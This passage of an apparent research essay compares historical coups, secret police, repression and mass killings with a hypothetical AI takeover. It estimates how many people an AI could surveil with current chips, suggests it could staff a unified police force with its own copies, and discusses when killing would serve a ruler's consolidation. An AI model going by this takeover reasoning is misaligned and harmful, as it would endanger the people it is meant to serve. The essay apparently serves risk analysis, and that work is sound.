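The DINA's downfall began in 1976, when it murdered Orlando Letelier, an exiled opponent of the regime, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt in Washington. The United States asked Chile to hand over some of the DINA's leaders, and senior officials began to see how much damage the organisation could do to the regime. In 1977 Pinochet replaced it with a new agency, the CNI. Many important DINA men joined the CNI, and violence increased again from 1980, but it never returned to its earlier level.

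Official counts of victims differ slightly. The first commission documented 3,428 cases, and Human Rights Watch (1992) reported that the commission reached conclusions about 2,279 executions and disappearances. The Center for Justice and Accountability, a human rights organisation, gives a figure of 2,296 plus another 899 cases, or about 3,200 in total. It also cites the 2004 report on torture, which counted at least 27,255 victims. The interior minister said in May 1975 that the authorities had arrested 41,359 people since the coup and released 36,605, although the government kept no proper central register of prisoners.

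Chile had roughly 10 million people in 1973, so the shares are:

| | Number of people | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or disappeared, 1973–1990 | about 3,200 | 0.03% (1 in 3,100) |
| Tortured, 1973–1990 | at least 27,255 | 0.27% (1 in 370) |
| Arrested by May 1975 | 41,359 | 0.41% (1 in 240) |

If an AI secured its power over 8 billion people by killing the same share of them as Pinochet killed in Chile, about 2.6 million would die. That is about a thousandth of the two billion deaths that Greenblatt expects from a takeover. The estimate may be too low, because Pinochet started with an obedient army and some public support, and an AI might have neither.

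### Repression after other coups

George Derpanopoulos and three other political scientists studied what happens after coups against dictators, and summarised their 2016 findings for Good Authority. About half of successful coups installed a new dictatorship, both during the Cold War and after it, while the share that led to democracy rose from 12 percent during the Cold War to 40 percent afterwards. When a coup founded a new dictatorship, repression was higher in the year after it than in the year before. When a coup led to democracy, repression fell, at least since the end of the Cold War.

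They also compared how many civilians governments and their supporters killed in the 12 months before and after each of 49 coup attempts since 1989. The median change was zero for failed coups, coups that founded dictatorships and coups that led to democracy. It was above zero only for the five coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime. Killings fell after just one attempt and rose sharply after some others. In Guinea, for instance, Captain Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, and security forces killed more than 150 people at anti-government protests in September 2009. With so few cases, the researchers couldn't be statistically confident that killings increase after coups.

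Deaths during African coups follow a similar pattern on Marshall's list, where the median is zero but a few very deadly coups greatly raise the average. So even if most new rulers kill few people, any particular one could kill many.

This research leaves out coups against democracies, such as Chile's. Bjørnskov and Pfaff (2021) included them in *Differences Matter*, using data from 1960 to 2010. They found that governments violate physical integrity rights more after a coup replaces a democracy with a dictatorship, although the effect fades with time. These rights include freedom from torture and political murder. Civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military ones in the year after taking power.

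Chile also fits the finding of Aaskoven and Bjørnskov's *Repression after Coups* that, in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, repression has increased more when plotters overthrew a left-wing government. Their explanation is that organisations able to mobilise large numbers of people often support such governments. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) are more hopeful about popular mobilisation. In *Clouds with silver linings*, they argue that a coup makes both democratic and autocratic change more likely, and that mobilisation is crucial in determining which follows.

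Researchers disagree more about failed coups. *Deterring threats and settling scores* (2020), which uses data from 1980 to 2015, finds that abuses increase after both failed and successful coups, and that retaliation lasts longer after the failed ones. Derpanopoulos and colleagues found no clear change in annual repression after failed coups against dictators. They used a different measure and set of countries, which could explain the disagreement.

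If these results carry over to AI, the amount of repression would depend heavily on how much organised opposition remained. An AI that gained control gradually, while many people still trusted it, might resemble a junta that most of the country tolerates. An AI that had just defeated several armies would face millions of people who had recently tried to destroy it.

### Why information matters

A ruler who knows exactly who is plotting can arrest only the plotters. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) work out what a ruler would do without that knowledge.

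In their model, a share *e* of the population are enemies of the ruler, who can be overthrown if enemies make up more than a share *t*. The secret police label each person as either an enemy or harmless, and get each label right with probability *r*. The ruler can "eliminate" people who have the enemy label, by executing, imprisoning or exiling them. The share of labelled people who really are enemies is

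*q* = *re* ÷ [*re* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*)]

To reduce the share of enemies in the remaining population to *t*, the ruler has to eliminate a share *m* of everyone:

*m* = (*e* − *t*) ÷ (*q* − *t*)

Suppose 10 percent of people are enemies and the ruler can survive with 5 percent. The accuracy of the police then makes an enormous difference:

| Accuracy of the police | Share of people eliminated | Innocent people eliminated, as a share of the population |
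|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 32.1% | 25.5% |

At 90 percent accuracy, half of the victims are innocent, because harmless people outnumber enemies nine to one and mislabeling 10 percent of them produces as many victims as correctly identifying 90 percent of the enemies. At 70 percent accuracy, the ruler eliminates about a third of the population, and about four in five of the victims are innocent.

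The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will deliberately kill and imprison people who are not real enemies. But the same model implies that a more secure ruler, meaning one with a higher *t*, eliminates fewer people, and that a ruler who can tolerate all of his enemies eliminates nobody.

### The evidence from Stalin's archives

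Gregory and his co-authors compared the model with three campaigns that Stalin ordered against ordinary Soviet citizens. Stalin was no longer a new ruler by then, so their comparison is evidence about how dictators keep power rather than about the aftermath of a coup.

The first campaign, in 1930, targeted richer peasants who might resist collective farming. Officials could identify them fairly easily by their land and livestock. Stalin set a limit of 60,000 for the most severe category of punishment, and the police executed or imprisoned about 65,000 people and deported many more. The leadership complained when officials punished poorer peasants by mistake. Only about a third of the people the police arrested that year ended up dead or in prison.

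The second campaign, in 1937 and 1938, was much less careful. Its list of targets was vague and included "socially dangerous elements". The police had about 500,000 informants and far more information than in 1930, but much of it was worthless. They tortured prisoners into naming friends and casual acquaintances, and sometimes picked victims because they had large apartments. About 85 percent of those arrested in 1937 were executed or imprisoned.

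Stalin began the second campaign with a limit of about 76,000 executions, but regional officials asked for more, partly for fear of seeming too lenient. The police executed about 387,000 people. According to Gregory and colleagues, Stalin thought it would be enough if 5 percent of those killed were truly enemies. Under the model, this makes sense only if fewer than 5 percent of the population were enemies, because otherwise he could have done at least as well by choosing victims at random.

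The comparison is suggestive, but it's a weak test. It covers only three campaigns, all in one country, and relies on guesses about how many enemies Stalin thought he had and how secure he felt. The researchers judge that he was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which should have led to less repression, but they argue that worse information and more perceived enemies outweighed this. That may be right, but a model with so many adjustable quantities can fit nearly any result. They acknowledge that they haven't proved Stalin reasoned this way.

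The model also leaves out the possibility that repression creates new enemies, which is Kalyvas's main reason for thinking that indiscriminate violence backfires. The economists point out that repression could either frighten people into obedience or turn them against the regime. They think Stalin's secrecy suggests he was worried about a backlash.

The third campaign, against national minorities such as Poles and Germans whom Stalin suspected of helping foreign powers, raises a more serious problem. The economists rate the police's information as extremely good, because internal passports recorded each person's nationality. Yet in 1937 and 1938 the police executed about 247,000 people in this campaign and imprisoned about 97,000. Knowing that someone was Polish gave the police almost no indication of whether that person was a spy.

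Better information reduces killing only if it helps the ruler identify people who are actually dangerous. Accurate records of nationality, religion or party membership can make indiscriminate violence easier.

### How secret police are organised

How a dictator organizes his secret police also affects how much he knows. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens argues that dictators have to choose between protecting themselves against coups and against popular uprisings. To prevent a coup, a dictator can staff his security forces from a narrow social group and divide them into competing agencies, so that none is strong enough to overthrow him. To prevent an uprising, he needs one well-coordinated agency with informants throughout society.

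Greitens expects security services split into several agencies to kill more people than a single unified agency. Divided agencies gather worse intelligence, so they find it harder to identify opponents before unrest starts. Their agents also have professional and social reasons to use violence. A unified agency can rely more on watching and intimidating people.

In Chile, one of her examples, she classes the security forces as divided until 1977 and unified under the CNI afterwards. Violence was much higher in the earlier period. The truth commission also found that other branches of the armed forces had kept their own repressive agencies alongside the DINA. But the 1977 change came after the DINA had devastated the MIR, and while the United States was putting pressure on Pinochet, so we can't tell how much the reorganisation contributed to the decline in violence.

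Dictatorships differ widely in how violent they are. According to figures Greitens cites, Brazil's military junta killed 18 people a year, while Argentina's killed 1,280. Brazil had about four times as many people, so the difference per person is even larger.

Dictatorships differ just as much in how closely they watch people. Greitens calculates that Chile had one internal security officer for every 2,600 people in the early 1970s, and that the Gestapo had one for every 2,000 in about 1940. The Soviet Union had one for every 5,830. East Germany had one for every 67, counting informants, and North Korea had one for every 40 in 2012. Close surveillance gives a ruler the option of using less violence, but he may have other reasons to be brutal. North Korea's human rights abuses, for example, are among the worst in the world.

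An AI might escape the choice that Greitens describes. A dictator divides his police because he can't trust them. An AI could instead staff a single agency with copies of itself, which would give it a unified force's ability to gather information without the usual risk of a coup. But an AI that depended on human police, or shared power with rival AIs, would face the same choice as a human dictator.

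### How many people an AI could watch

The earlier calculation on LessWrong gave an AI about five tokens per person per minute, assuming it could process 10<sup>16</sup> tokens in six months. The commenter imagined a model trained for six months, using all the computing power available, on the equivalent of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. It could then process text about five times as efficiently as it had trained on it. People are silent most of the time, so someone who speaks 15,000 words a day, or roughly 20,000 tokens, averages only 14 tokens a minute over the day and night. Even this AI could therefore read about a third of what everyone said, if it did nothing else.

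We can redo the calculation with a rough figure for 2026. Suppose the world's AI chips are together as powerful as 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Suppose also that the AI uses 100 billion parameters to process each token, which takes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, and that the chips run at 20 percent of their maximum speed. The number of tokens per second is then

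(2 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>

This is 150 tokens per person per minute, about thirty times the earlier figure and ten times what an average person says. If each copy of the AI processed 50 tokens a second, there would be 400 million copies, or one for every 20 people. That is more watchers per person than East Germany had, and the copies wouldn't need to sleep.

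These inputs are guesses, and the result is proportional to the number of chips. A new ruler would also be unlikely to control all the chips, or to spare them all for surveillance. With a tenth of them, the AI would have 15 tokens per person per minute, barely enough to read everything people said. It could use less computing power by screening conversations with a much smaller model and passing only the suspicious ones to a more capable model. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about a hundredth as much computing power per token.

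So computing power is less of an obstacle than the original calculation suggests, and an AI that took over with today's chips might have enough of it to watch people instead of having to kill them. Accuracy could be the harder problem. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the AI, or 80,000 people worldwide, and the AI classifies each person correctly 99.9 percent of the time. It will flag nearly all of the plotters, but also about 8 million innocent people, so only about 1 percent of the people it flags will be plotters.

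Stalin might have shot all 8 million people flagged. An AI could instead investigate them more closely, because after narrowing its search from 8 billion people it could spend a thousand times as much computing power on each one. Even if it detained them all, it would be holding fewer people than the world's prisons already do. It would still miss about 80 plotters, and if they could build a rival superintelligence, as Soares fears, even a very good surveillance system might not be enough.

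The calculation also leaves out how the AI would hear people. Billions of people carry phones, but they can leave them at home, talk in places without microphones, or use encrypted messages and code words. Video would reveal more than speech but would take many more tokens to process. But the AI might not need to watch everyone, since most people lack the skills to threaten it.

Someone then has to arrest the plotters. The DINA had agents who could go to a suspect's house, but an AI without robots or obedient human police couldn't detain anyone, even if it knew about every plot. If it could still launch missiles or release a virus, it might find killing people easier than arresting them.

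## When a seizure of power leads to mass killing

Most coups kill few people or none, and most new rulers are fairly selective about their victims. But some people who seized power went on to kill hundreds of thousands of their country's inhabitants, and coups are among the events that most often occur shortly before a government starts a mass killing.

### Coups as triggers

Researchers know fairly well which countries are at risk of mass killing. These countries tend to be large, poor and undemocratic, and many are fighting a civil war. Such conditions change slowly, so they don't explain why the killing starts in a particular year. *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025) tests seven kinds of events that might explain the timing, across all countries from 1989 to 2017: government losses in battle, rebel killings of civilians, conflict spilling over from abroad,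 violent protests, nonviolent protests, failed coups and successful coups.

Chesler and Verdeja used event coincidence analysis, which counts how often one kind of event follows another within a set time and compares that count with what chance would produce. Successful coups and heavy battlefield losses were the strongest and most consistent triggers, especially in unstable autocracies with little rule of law. Spillover from abroad, rebel killings of civilians, and protests in general didn't systematically trigger mass killing, though violent protests had a weak effect in autocracies.

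An earlier study, *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino, 2016), found a similar pattern in the 32 state-led mass killings that began between 1990 and 2013, using a threshold of 1,000 deaths. In 44 percent of them, a new national leader had taken power in the 12 months before the killing began, compared with 16 percent in the year before that and 9 percent in the fifth year before the killing. Coup attempts and first major rebel attacks, which Valentino counts together, also became much more common as the killing approached.

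Ordinary coups make up only a small part of this, though. Valentino names a new leader as the main trigger in six cases. In four of them (Chad, Congo-Brazzaville and Afghanistan twice), the new leader's side had just won a civil war. Of the other two, Rwanda in 1994 and Haiti in 1991, only Haiti was a typical military coup. In nearly all of the eight cases where he blames a coup attempt or a first attack, the fighting began with a rebellion.

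War may also explain some of the link between coups and killing. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars, and *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) found civil war to be the most consistent predictor of genocide and political mass murder. When a government is losing a war, it is more likely to face a coup and its army is more likely to attack civilians who might be helping the rebels, so the coup could come before the killing without causing it.

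War can't explain the mass killing that followed Egypt's 2013 coup. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July, and his supporters set up protest camps in Cairo, including one at Rabaa that held an estimated 85,000 people. On 14 August security forces fired on the Rabaa camp for about 12 hours and killed hundreds. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Exploring the Causes of State-Led Mass Killing in Egypt* treats the massacre as part of a longer mass killing that began after the coup. It quotes the sociologist Amy Austin Holmes, who describes the camps as the biggest challenge to the new government's consolidation of power and says that few if any of the security forces refused to shoot. Davidson and colleagues treat soldiers' ability to refuse orders as one of the main limits on dictators, but it didn't protect the protesters at Rabaa.

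### Killing one group to defeat another

Egypt's new rulers attacked people who were openly resisting them. It's harder to see why a ruler would kill huge numbers of people who pose little threat to him while his most dangerous rivals sit in his own government. A purge may provoke those rivals into a coup, and indiscriminate violence creates new enemies, so a ruler who wanted to survive would presumably take these risks one at a time.

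But van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, argues that the killing can be a way of getting at the rivals. He divides the process into five stages, which partly overlap:

1. The leader and his rivals each have armed supporters. Whoever loses power may also lose his life or freedom, and neither side can trust the other not to strike first.
2. The leader raises a force that his rivals don't control. It is often a militia of poor young men, who get loot and status from violence.
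3. The militia attacks some other group, such as an ethnic minority or a social class, in public. It threatens people who object and forces others to join in, so the killing seems to have wide support.
4. Local officials and officers have to help, stand aside or resist. Most of them give in, including many who had supported the rivals.
5. The rivals no longer have enough supporters to protect them, and the leader purges them.

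The fourth stage matters most. If the leader attacked his rivals directly, their supporters would have to unite and fight, but when he attacks someone else, they can save themselves by doing nothing. The few who do resist show him whom to kill or replace. Officials face much the same coordination problem as officers in a coup, because one who might resist alongside his neighbours will probably not resist alone.

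### Rwanda in 1994

By early 1994 Rwanda's Hutu leaders had split into hardliners and reformers, and the government had been fighting rebels, most of them Tutsi, on and off since 1990. On 6 April someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana and the army's chief of staff. The hardliners killed leading Hutu moderates, installed their own government and began massacring Tutsi civilians. Reformist officers briefly controlled the army, and for three days they exchanged gunfire and artillery fire with the Presidential Guard in and around the capital.

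Militias then spread the killing across the country. A Hutu caught protecting Tutsi had to kill them or die as a traitor. Resistance was strongest where reformers ran the local government. But once neighbouring districts had fallen, militias came in from outside, and local officials gave in, fled or died. Within two weeks the hardliners controlled all the territory the rebels hadn't taken. By then, van der Maat says, they had also purged the reformist military command and all the reformist prefects, who were in charge of regional security.

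The hardliners and their militias killed more than half a million Tutsi, in a country of about seven million people. The killing won them the power struggle inside the state, but they lost the war to the rebels. Senior officers had gone into hiding, the militias fled without fighting, and the government fell after three and a half months.

The political scientist Scott Straus argues instead that the hardliners turned to genocide in a desperate attempt to win the war. Van der Maat objects that much of the killing took place in areas the government held securely, where it could have used selective violence against anyone actually helping the rebels. The objection is reasonable, but frightened leaders may not have reasoned so carefully, and they could have wanted to defeat both the rebels and the reformers.

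### Indonesia in 1965 and 1966

In 1965 President Sukarno stayed in power by balancing the army against the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI), a legal party with about three million members. Early on 1 October, a group of soldiers led by a lieutenant colonel in the palace guard kidnapped and killed six senior generals. They occupied the national radio station and announced that they had saved Sukarno from a coup. They did not target Major General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve. He talked some of their troops into giving up, retook the radio station that evening and defeated the movement within about a day.

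So far this was an ordinary failed coup. Few people died, and the weaker side soon gave up.

Suharto and his allies then blamed the entire PKI. Some of its leaders had taken part in the plot, but nearly all of its members knew nothing about it. Army newspapers printed invented stories about communist women mutilating the dead generals. From October, army units moved through Java and later Bali, rounding up party members and people from unions, peasant groups and women's organisations linked to the party. The units also armed and trained civilian militias, many of them from Muslim youth groups, to help with the killing.

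By about March 1966 the army and the militias had probably killed between 500,000 and a million people, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the population. The army imprisoned hundreds of thousands more without trial, some of them for over a decade. The violence was mostly indiscriminate. The killers often worked from lists of names, which made it look selective, but they chose people for belonging to legal organisations, regardless of what those people had done.

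The killing helped Suharto take power. The PKI was the only civilian organisation big enough to resist the army across much of the country, and without it Sukarno had little means of opposing the generals. On 11 March 1966, with troops near his palace, he signed an order giving Suharto broad powers to restore order. Suharto banned the PKI the next day and arrested 15 ministers a week later. He became acting president in 1967 and ruled until 1998. Van der Maat adds that the violence let him sideline General Nasution, his former superior.

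The Indonesian case only partly fits the theory of genocidal consolidation. Suharto was a general taking power rather than a leader defending it, though the theory allows for this. More importantly, the PKI was the army's main rival rather than a convenient scapegoat, so one can explain its destruction without supposing that Suharto's real target was someone else.

Suharto probably didn't need to kill so many people. Most communists didn't fight back. In West Java the army relied more on mass arrests, and far fewer people died there. But a new ruler who can't tell which of three million party members are dangerous, and can't watch or imprison them all, may decide that killing is safer.

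He may also stop once he feels secure. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* distinguishes three ways mass atrocities end. In one, the killers get what they wanted. The Indonesian massacres ended more or less this way, and more than 99 percent of the population was still alive and under Suharto's rule. His army began another mass killing in 1975, when it invaded East Timor.

### How well the theory does in the data

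Van der Maat tested his theory on the 31 cases he found since 1945 in which a government killed at least 10,000 civilians in a year. In 19 of them, the government attacked civilians to cut off food, shelter and recruits for guerrillas active in the area. He treats the other 12 as genocidal consolidation. In those 12 cases, governments killed between eight and eleven million people, more than twice as many as died in battle in wars between states over the same period.

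He first checked whether these 12 killings began at times of rivalry within the regime, which he measured by whether there had been a coup, an attempted coup or a rumoured one. A mass killing outside guerrilla war was about eight times as likely to begin after a year with one of these events as after a year without. For a large country with some guerrilla activity, like Indonesia before 1998, he estimates the yearly risk at 1 percent without rivalry and 5.6 percent with it. With only 12 cases, the second figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 18.4 percent.

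He then looked at purges of people powerful enough to threaten the leader. These took place in 22 of the 44 years of genocidal consolidation, but in only 13 percent of the other years he studied. The leaders in power during those 44 years carried out such purges in only 3 of their 87 other years in power, so they weren't purging rivals throughout their rule.

Finally, Van der Maat tested whether killing helped leaders survive, comparing ten who started a genocidal consolidation with others who seemed about as likely to start one but didn't. The ten were less likely to die violently or go to prison within five years, but no less likely to go into exile. Their risk of losing power to rebels or a foreign army may have been higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

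This last result is the least convincing because it covers only leaders who managed to start a mass killing. If a leader's rivals overthrew him as soon as he tried, he wouldn't be among the ten, and the strategy would look safer than it was.

### Cambodia and the role of ideology

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, probably killed a larger share of their own people than any other modern government. They took power in Cambodia in April 1975 by winning a civil war rather than through a coup. They emptied the cities, abolished money and put nearly everyone to work in the countryside. They killed people connected with the old government, and later members of ethnic minorities and anyone they accused of having "a Vietnamese mind". By the time Vietnam's army drove them out in January 1979, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's nearly 8 million people had died. Many died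 of hunger, exhaustion and disease, and the regime executed most of the rest.

Even in Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge did not aim to kill everyone. They needed people to grow rice, and Pol Pot wanted the population to reach 15 to 20 million within ten years. But they did try to wipe out some groups, including the ethnic Vietnamese who had stayed in the country.

The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's population, which is close to the 25 percent that Greenblatt expects an AI takeover itself to kill. But they did so over almost four years, after they had won.

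Van der Maat attributes much of this to a struggle for power. By 1979 Pol Pot had purged more than half of the regime's highest-ranking members, including the leaders of five of the country's six main zones. He took the most rice from the Northwest, which a rival controlled, and let people there starve.

Others put more weight on leaders' beliefs. Valentino argued in an earlier book that, outside guerrilla wars, leaders carry out mass killings because they think certain groups threaten the communist or racially pure society they want to build. Van der Maat replies that this doesn't explain the timing. A fanatic who wanted to stay alive would secure his power first and kill his imagined enemies afterwards, yet Pol Pot and Rwanda's hardliners started killing while they had dangerous rivals. He adds that an ideology leaves many choices open, and that nothing in communism required Pol Pot to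 starve the Northwest in particular.

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) offers the best evidence that beliefs matter. Kim compares leaders who came to power through a revolution, meaning that they overthrew the old institutions and transformed society, with other leaders between 1955 and 2004. He defines mass killing as the destruction of a substantial part of an ethnic or political group, with no fixed number of deaths. Mass killings began in about 2 of every 100 years under revolutionary leaders, compared with 0.8 under leaders who took power irregularly without a revolution, often in a coup, and 0.3 under those who took office by the normal rules. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant, with or without controls for factors like war and instability.

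He suggests several reasons why revolutionaries kill more. They want to remake society, which turns large groups of people into obstacles. Most successful revolutionaries have taken enormous risks, and many have learned that violence works. They also tend to command loyal, disciplined organisations formed during the struggle. A general who takes power in a quick coup usually has less ambitious aims, and can't assume that his soldiers would obey an order to massacre civilians.

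Among revolutionaries, only those with an exclusionary ideology, which justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people, were significantly more likely to start a mass killing.

Kim's result partly reflects how his data classify leaders. The data count a leader as revolutionary only if the new government went on to make radical changes, so they count a coup leader who makes such changes as a revolutionary instead. This makes the remaining coup leaders look less violent than coup leaders as a whole. For example, Kim cites Idi Amin's Uganda as a case of killing after a revolution, though Amin took power in a military coup.

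The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to. Kim finds that revolutionaries are most dangerous just after taking power, when their rivals are presumably strongest, but that the risk rises again after about six years. Insecurity in the first years can't explain the second rise, but leaders can also face rivals later. Mao was in open conflict with his deputy when he launched the Cultural Revolution, 17 years after taking power. Van der Maat accepts that ideology may affect whom a regime attacks and how it finds willing killers.

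The US Holocaust Memorial Museum forecasts mass killing with one model based on threats to rulers and another based on the character of the regime. Neither rated Egypt as especially dangerous in 2013, but a third model that combined the two did.

### How often a coup leads to mass killing

We can get a rough base rate by matching coups against van der Maat's list of 31 mass killings. Of the 227 successful coups that Powell and Thyne counted, 215 took place between 1950 and 2002. Van der Maat's list runs to 2004, so it covers about two years after even the latest of these coups. The answer then depends on what we count:

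| What counts | Coups that qualify | Share of 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing outside guerrilla war, within two years of a clear coup | 2: Nigeria (July 1966), Uganda (1971) | 0.9% |
| All killing on this scale within two years of a clear coup | 5: the above, plus Afghanistan (1978), El Salvador (1979), Guatemala (1982) | 2.3% |
| The same, with disputed coups | 10: the above, plus South Vietnam (1965), Indonesia (1965–66), Pakistan (1969), Uganda (1980), Rwanda (1994) | 4.7% |
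| The same, however long after the coup | 17: the above, plus Zaire (1965), Burundi (1966), Iraq (1968), Sudan (1969), Somalia (1969), Syria (1970), Sudan (1989) | 7.9% |

The cases are disputed for different reasons. Suharto defeated a coup and then took months to push Sukarno aside. Rwanda's hardliners took over after an assassination. South Vietnam's generals replaced a civilian government that had resigned. Pakistan's president handed power to the head of the army, whose troops began killing people in what is now Bangladesh exactly two years later. Soldiers removed Uganda's president in May 1980, but a different president won a disputed election that December, and his army did most of the killing. Some of these cases may be missing from the 215, which would make the true shares slightly smaller.

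Some choices in the other rows are debatable too. Van der Maat lists the mass killing in Afghanistan under President Daoud, whom communist officers killed when they took power in April 1978. It belongs in the table because the new rulers carried it out. Burundi in 1993 is missing, despite the massacres that followed, because the plotters didn't hold power for seven days. El Salvador and Guatemala are included, but both armies were killing civilians before the coups and might have continued without them.

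Another researcher might also start from a different list. Van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* lists 19 high-risk cases in which a leader did not start a mass killing outside guerrilla war. They include Mobutu in 1960 and 1965, the years of his two coups in Congo, and Ne Win in 1962, when he seized power in Burma. They also include Mengistu of Ethiopia, even though his campaign of terror in the late 1970s killed tens of thousands of people by many estimates.

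Lowering the threshold makes a bigger difference. *One for All*, an article on state violence and rebel groups, counts 90 state-led mass killings with at least 1,000 victims between 1955 and 2005, about three times as many as van der Maat lists. If coups came before the same share of these smaller killings, the figure in the second row would rise to about 7 percent and the figure in the third to about 14 percent.

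Recent coups give reason for concern. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion* counts 11 successful military takeovers in Africa between 2020 and December 2025. The two generals behind one of them, in Sudan in 2021, went to war with each other in 2023. Burma's army also seized power in 2021 and soon faced a nationwide rebellion. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024-25* lists mass killings as ongoing in both countries, though both also had mass killings before these coups.

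So perhaps one successful coup in 20 to one in 50 leads within two years to killing on the scale of 10,000 deaths a year. This may seem hard to square with the finding that coups are among the strongest triggers of mass killing, but the two are answers to different questions. Van der Maat's data on rivalry show how both can be true:

| | Followed by a mass killing outside guerrilla war | Total country-years | Share |
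|---|---|---|---|
| Years with a coup, an attempt or a rumour of one | 6 | 292 | 2.1% |
| Other years | 6 | 2,272 | 0.3% |

Half of the 12 mass killings came after a year of coups or coup rumours, so someone who studies mass killings will often find coups just before them. But 286 of the 292 years with coups or rumours led to no mass killing, because mass killing is much rarer than plotting. Even at the lower threshold of 1,000 deaths, only slightly more than 1 percent of countries see a new mass killing in an average year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019-2020*.

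The low base rate is only a starting point for estimating the risk of mass killing after an AI takeover. In the same data, mass killing is several times more likely when the new ruler has strong rivals, is losing a war or wants to transform society, and an AI might be in all three situations at once.

### Motives an AI with rivals might share

Genocidal consolidation requires several powers that share a state and can't safely attack each other. Misaligned AIs could be in this position if each controlled some of the world's armies and ministries. One of them might then order the killing of a group of people so that it could identify and remove officials who disobeyed.

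However, this motive depends on human officials and militias who could change sides. An AI that relied on robots or copies of itself would not need to test human loyalties this way, and one that could read most of what people said could learn their loyalties more easily. The theory applies better to people who use AI to seize power, since they might have human rivals with armed supporters, but good surveillance would also make it easier for them to learn who was loyal.

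In the other 19 mass killings on van der Maat's list, governments killed civilians because an enemy depended on them. This motive seems more likely to carry over to AI. An AI at war with another might kill the people who ran its rival's power stations and chip factories, and Chesler and Verdeja's results suggest that the danger would be greatest when the AI was losing. This would be one form of the war between AIs that Christiano fears. If the rival could manage without people, the AI would gain much less by killing them, though many could still die in the fighting.

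By Kim's criteria, a misaligned AI would also resemble a revolutionary more than a coup leader. It might want to change the world drastically, and its copies would probably be more disciplined than any party or army. If it tried to take over when failure was likely, it would also show that it tolerates risk. But Kim found a significantly higher risk only among revolutionaries whose ideology marked certain people for persecution, and an AI might be indifferent to people rather than hostile to them. No ruler in his data was indifferent to whether the country had any inhabitants, so we can't use his results to judge how dangerous such an AI would be.

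An AI without serious rivals would have less reason to kill people while taking power. But van der Maat's point about timing also applies to it. If it had a long-term aim that would kill people, and cared about its own survival, it would do better to wait until nobody could stop it. A nearly bloodless takeover would therefore give people little evidence about whether the AI would kill them later.

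## Whether rulers need the people they rule

Critics of the comparison with coups say that dictators spare people because they need someone to rule. If so, the low death tolls of past coups are weak evidence of how an AI that could do without people would treat them. Nobody can observe such an AI yet, but some human rulers have needed their subjects much less than others. If dependence protects people, we would expect those rulers to have killed more of their subjects.

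### How rulers depend on people

Rulers depend on soldiers and officials to obey them, on workers to produce things and pay taxes, and on foreigners to buy exports, lend money and sell weapons.

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of whose support a ruler needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who rules, such as voters in a democracy or party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, which might be millions of voters or a few dozen officers. A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, like cash and jobs, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

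Suppose a country has 10 million people and its ruler has $500 million to spend. He can buy clean water, worth $100 to each person, or hand the money to his coalition. If he needs 1,000 supporters, the cash comes to $500,000 each, and none of them would rather have the water. If he needs 6 million, the cash comes to about $83 each, and they would all rather have the water. He should switch from cash to water when the coalition reaches

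$500 million ÷ $100 = 5 million people

The water is worth $1 billion to the country as a whole, twice what it costs. But the ruler buys it only if he needs the support of more than half the population.

A small coalition can also be loyal. Suppose a rival would need 1,000 supporters too, and would pick them at random from a selectorate of 100,000. A current coalition member would have a 1 percent chance of being picked, so his expected payment under the rival would fall from $500,000 to $5,000. If the selectorate had only 2,000 members, he would have a 50 percent chance and could expect $250,000, so the ruler would have to pay him much more to keep him loyal.

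The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of it disappears with proper controls for democracy. But the logic is still useful here because it distinguishes neglecting people from killing them. A ruler with a small coalition has little reason to buy clean water for everyone else. But not needing their support doesn't give him a reason to kill them, and most of them still pay taxes.

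For a completely selfish ruler, killing someone pays only if

*g* + *d* > *w* + *k*

Here *g* is what the ruler gains by taking the land and other resources the person uses, *d* is the danger the person poses, *w* is the value of the person's work and taxes, and *k* is the expense and risk of the killing. *w* is higher when the ruler depends on workers. *k* is higher when the ruler depends on soldiers, who may mutiny, or on foreigners, who may impose sanctions.

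An AI that got nothing from people's work would have a *w* of zero. Even then, it would gain by killing them only if they were dangerous or had something it wanted, and if killing them was easy enough.

### South Korea in December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials since he took office, and was trying to cut his budget.

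The Constitutional Court later described what Yoon did next, in a ruling that appears in English in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). A decree banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties. Soldiers landed at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough legislators arrived to hold a vote. He phoned the head of the national police six times, and the police sealed off the Assembly grounds. His defence minister told a military intelligence chief to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and several party leaders. Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission and took the staff's phones.

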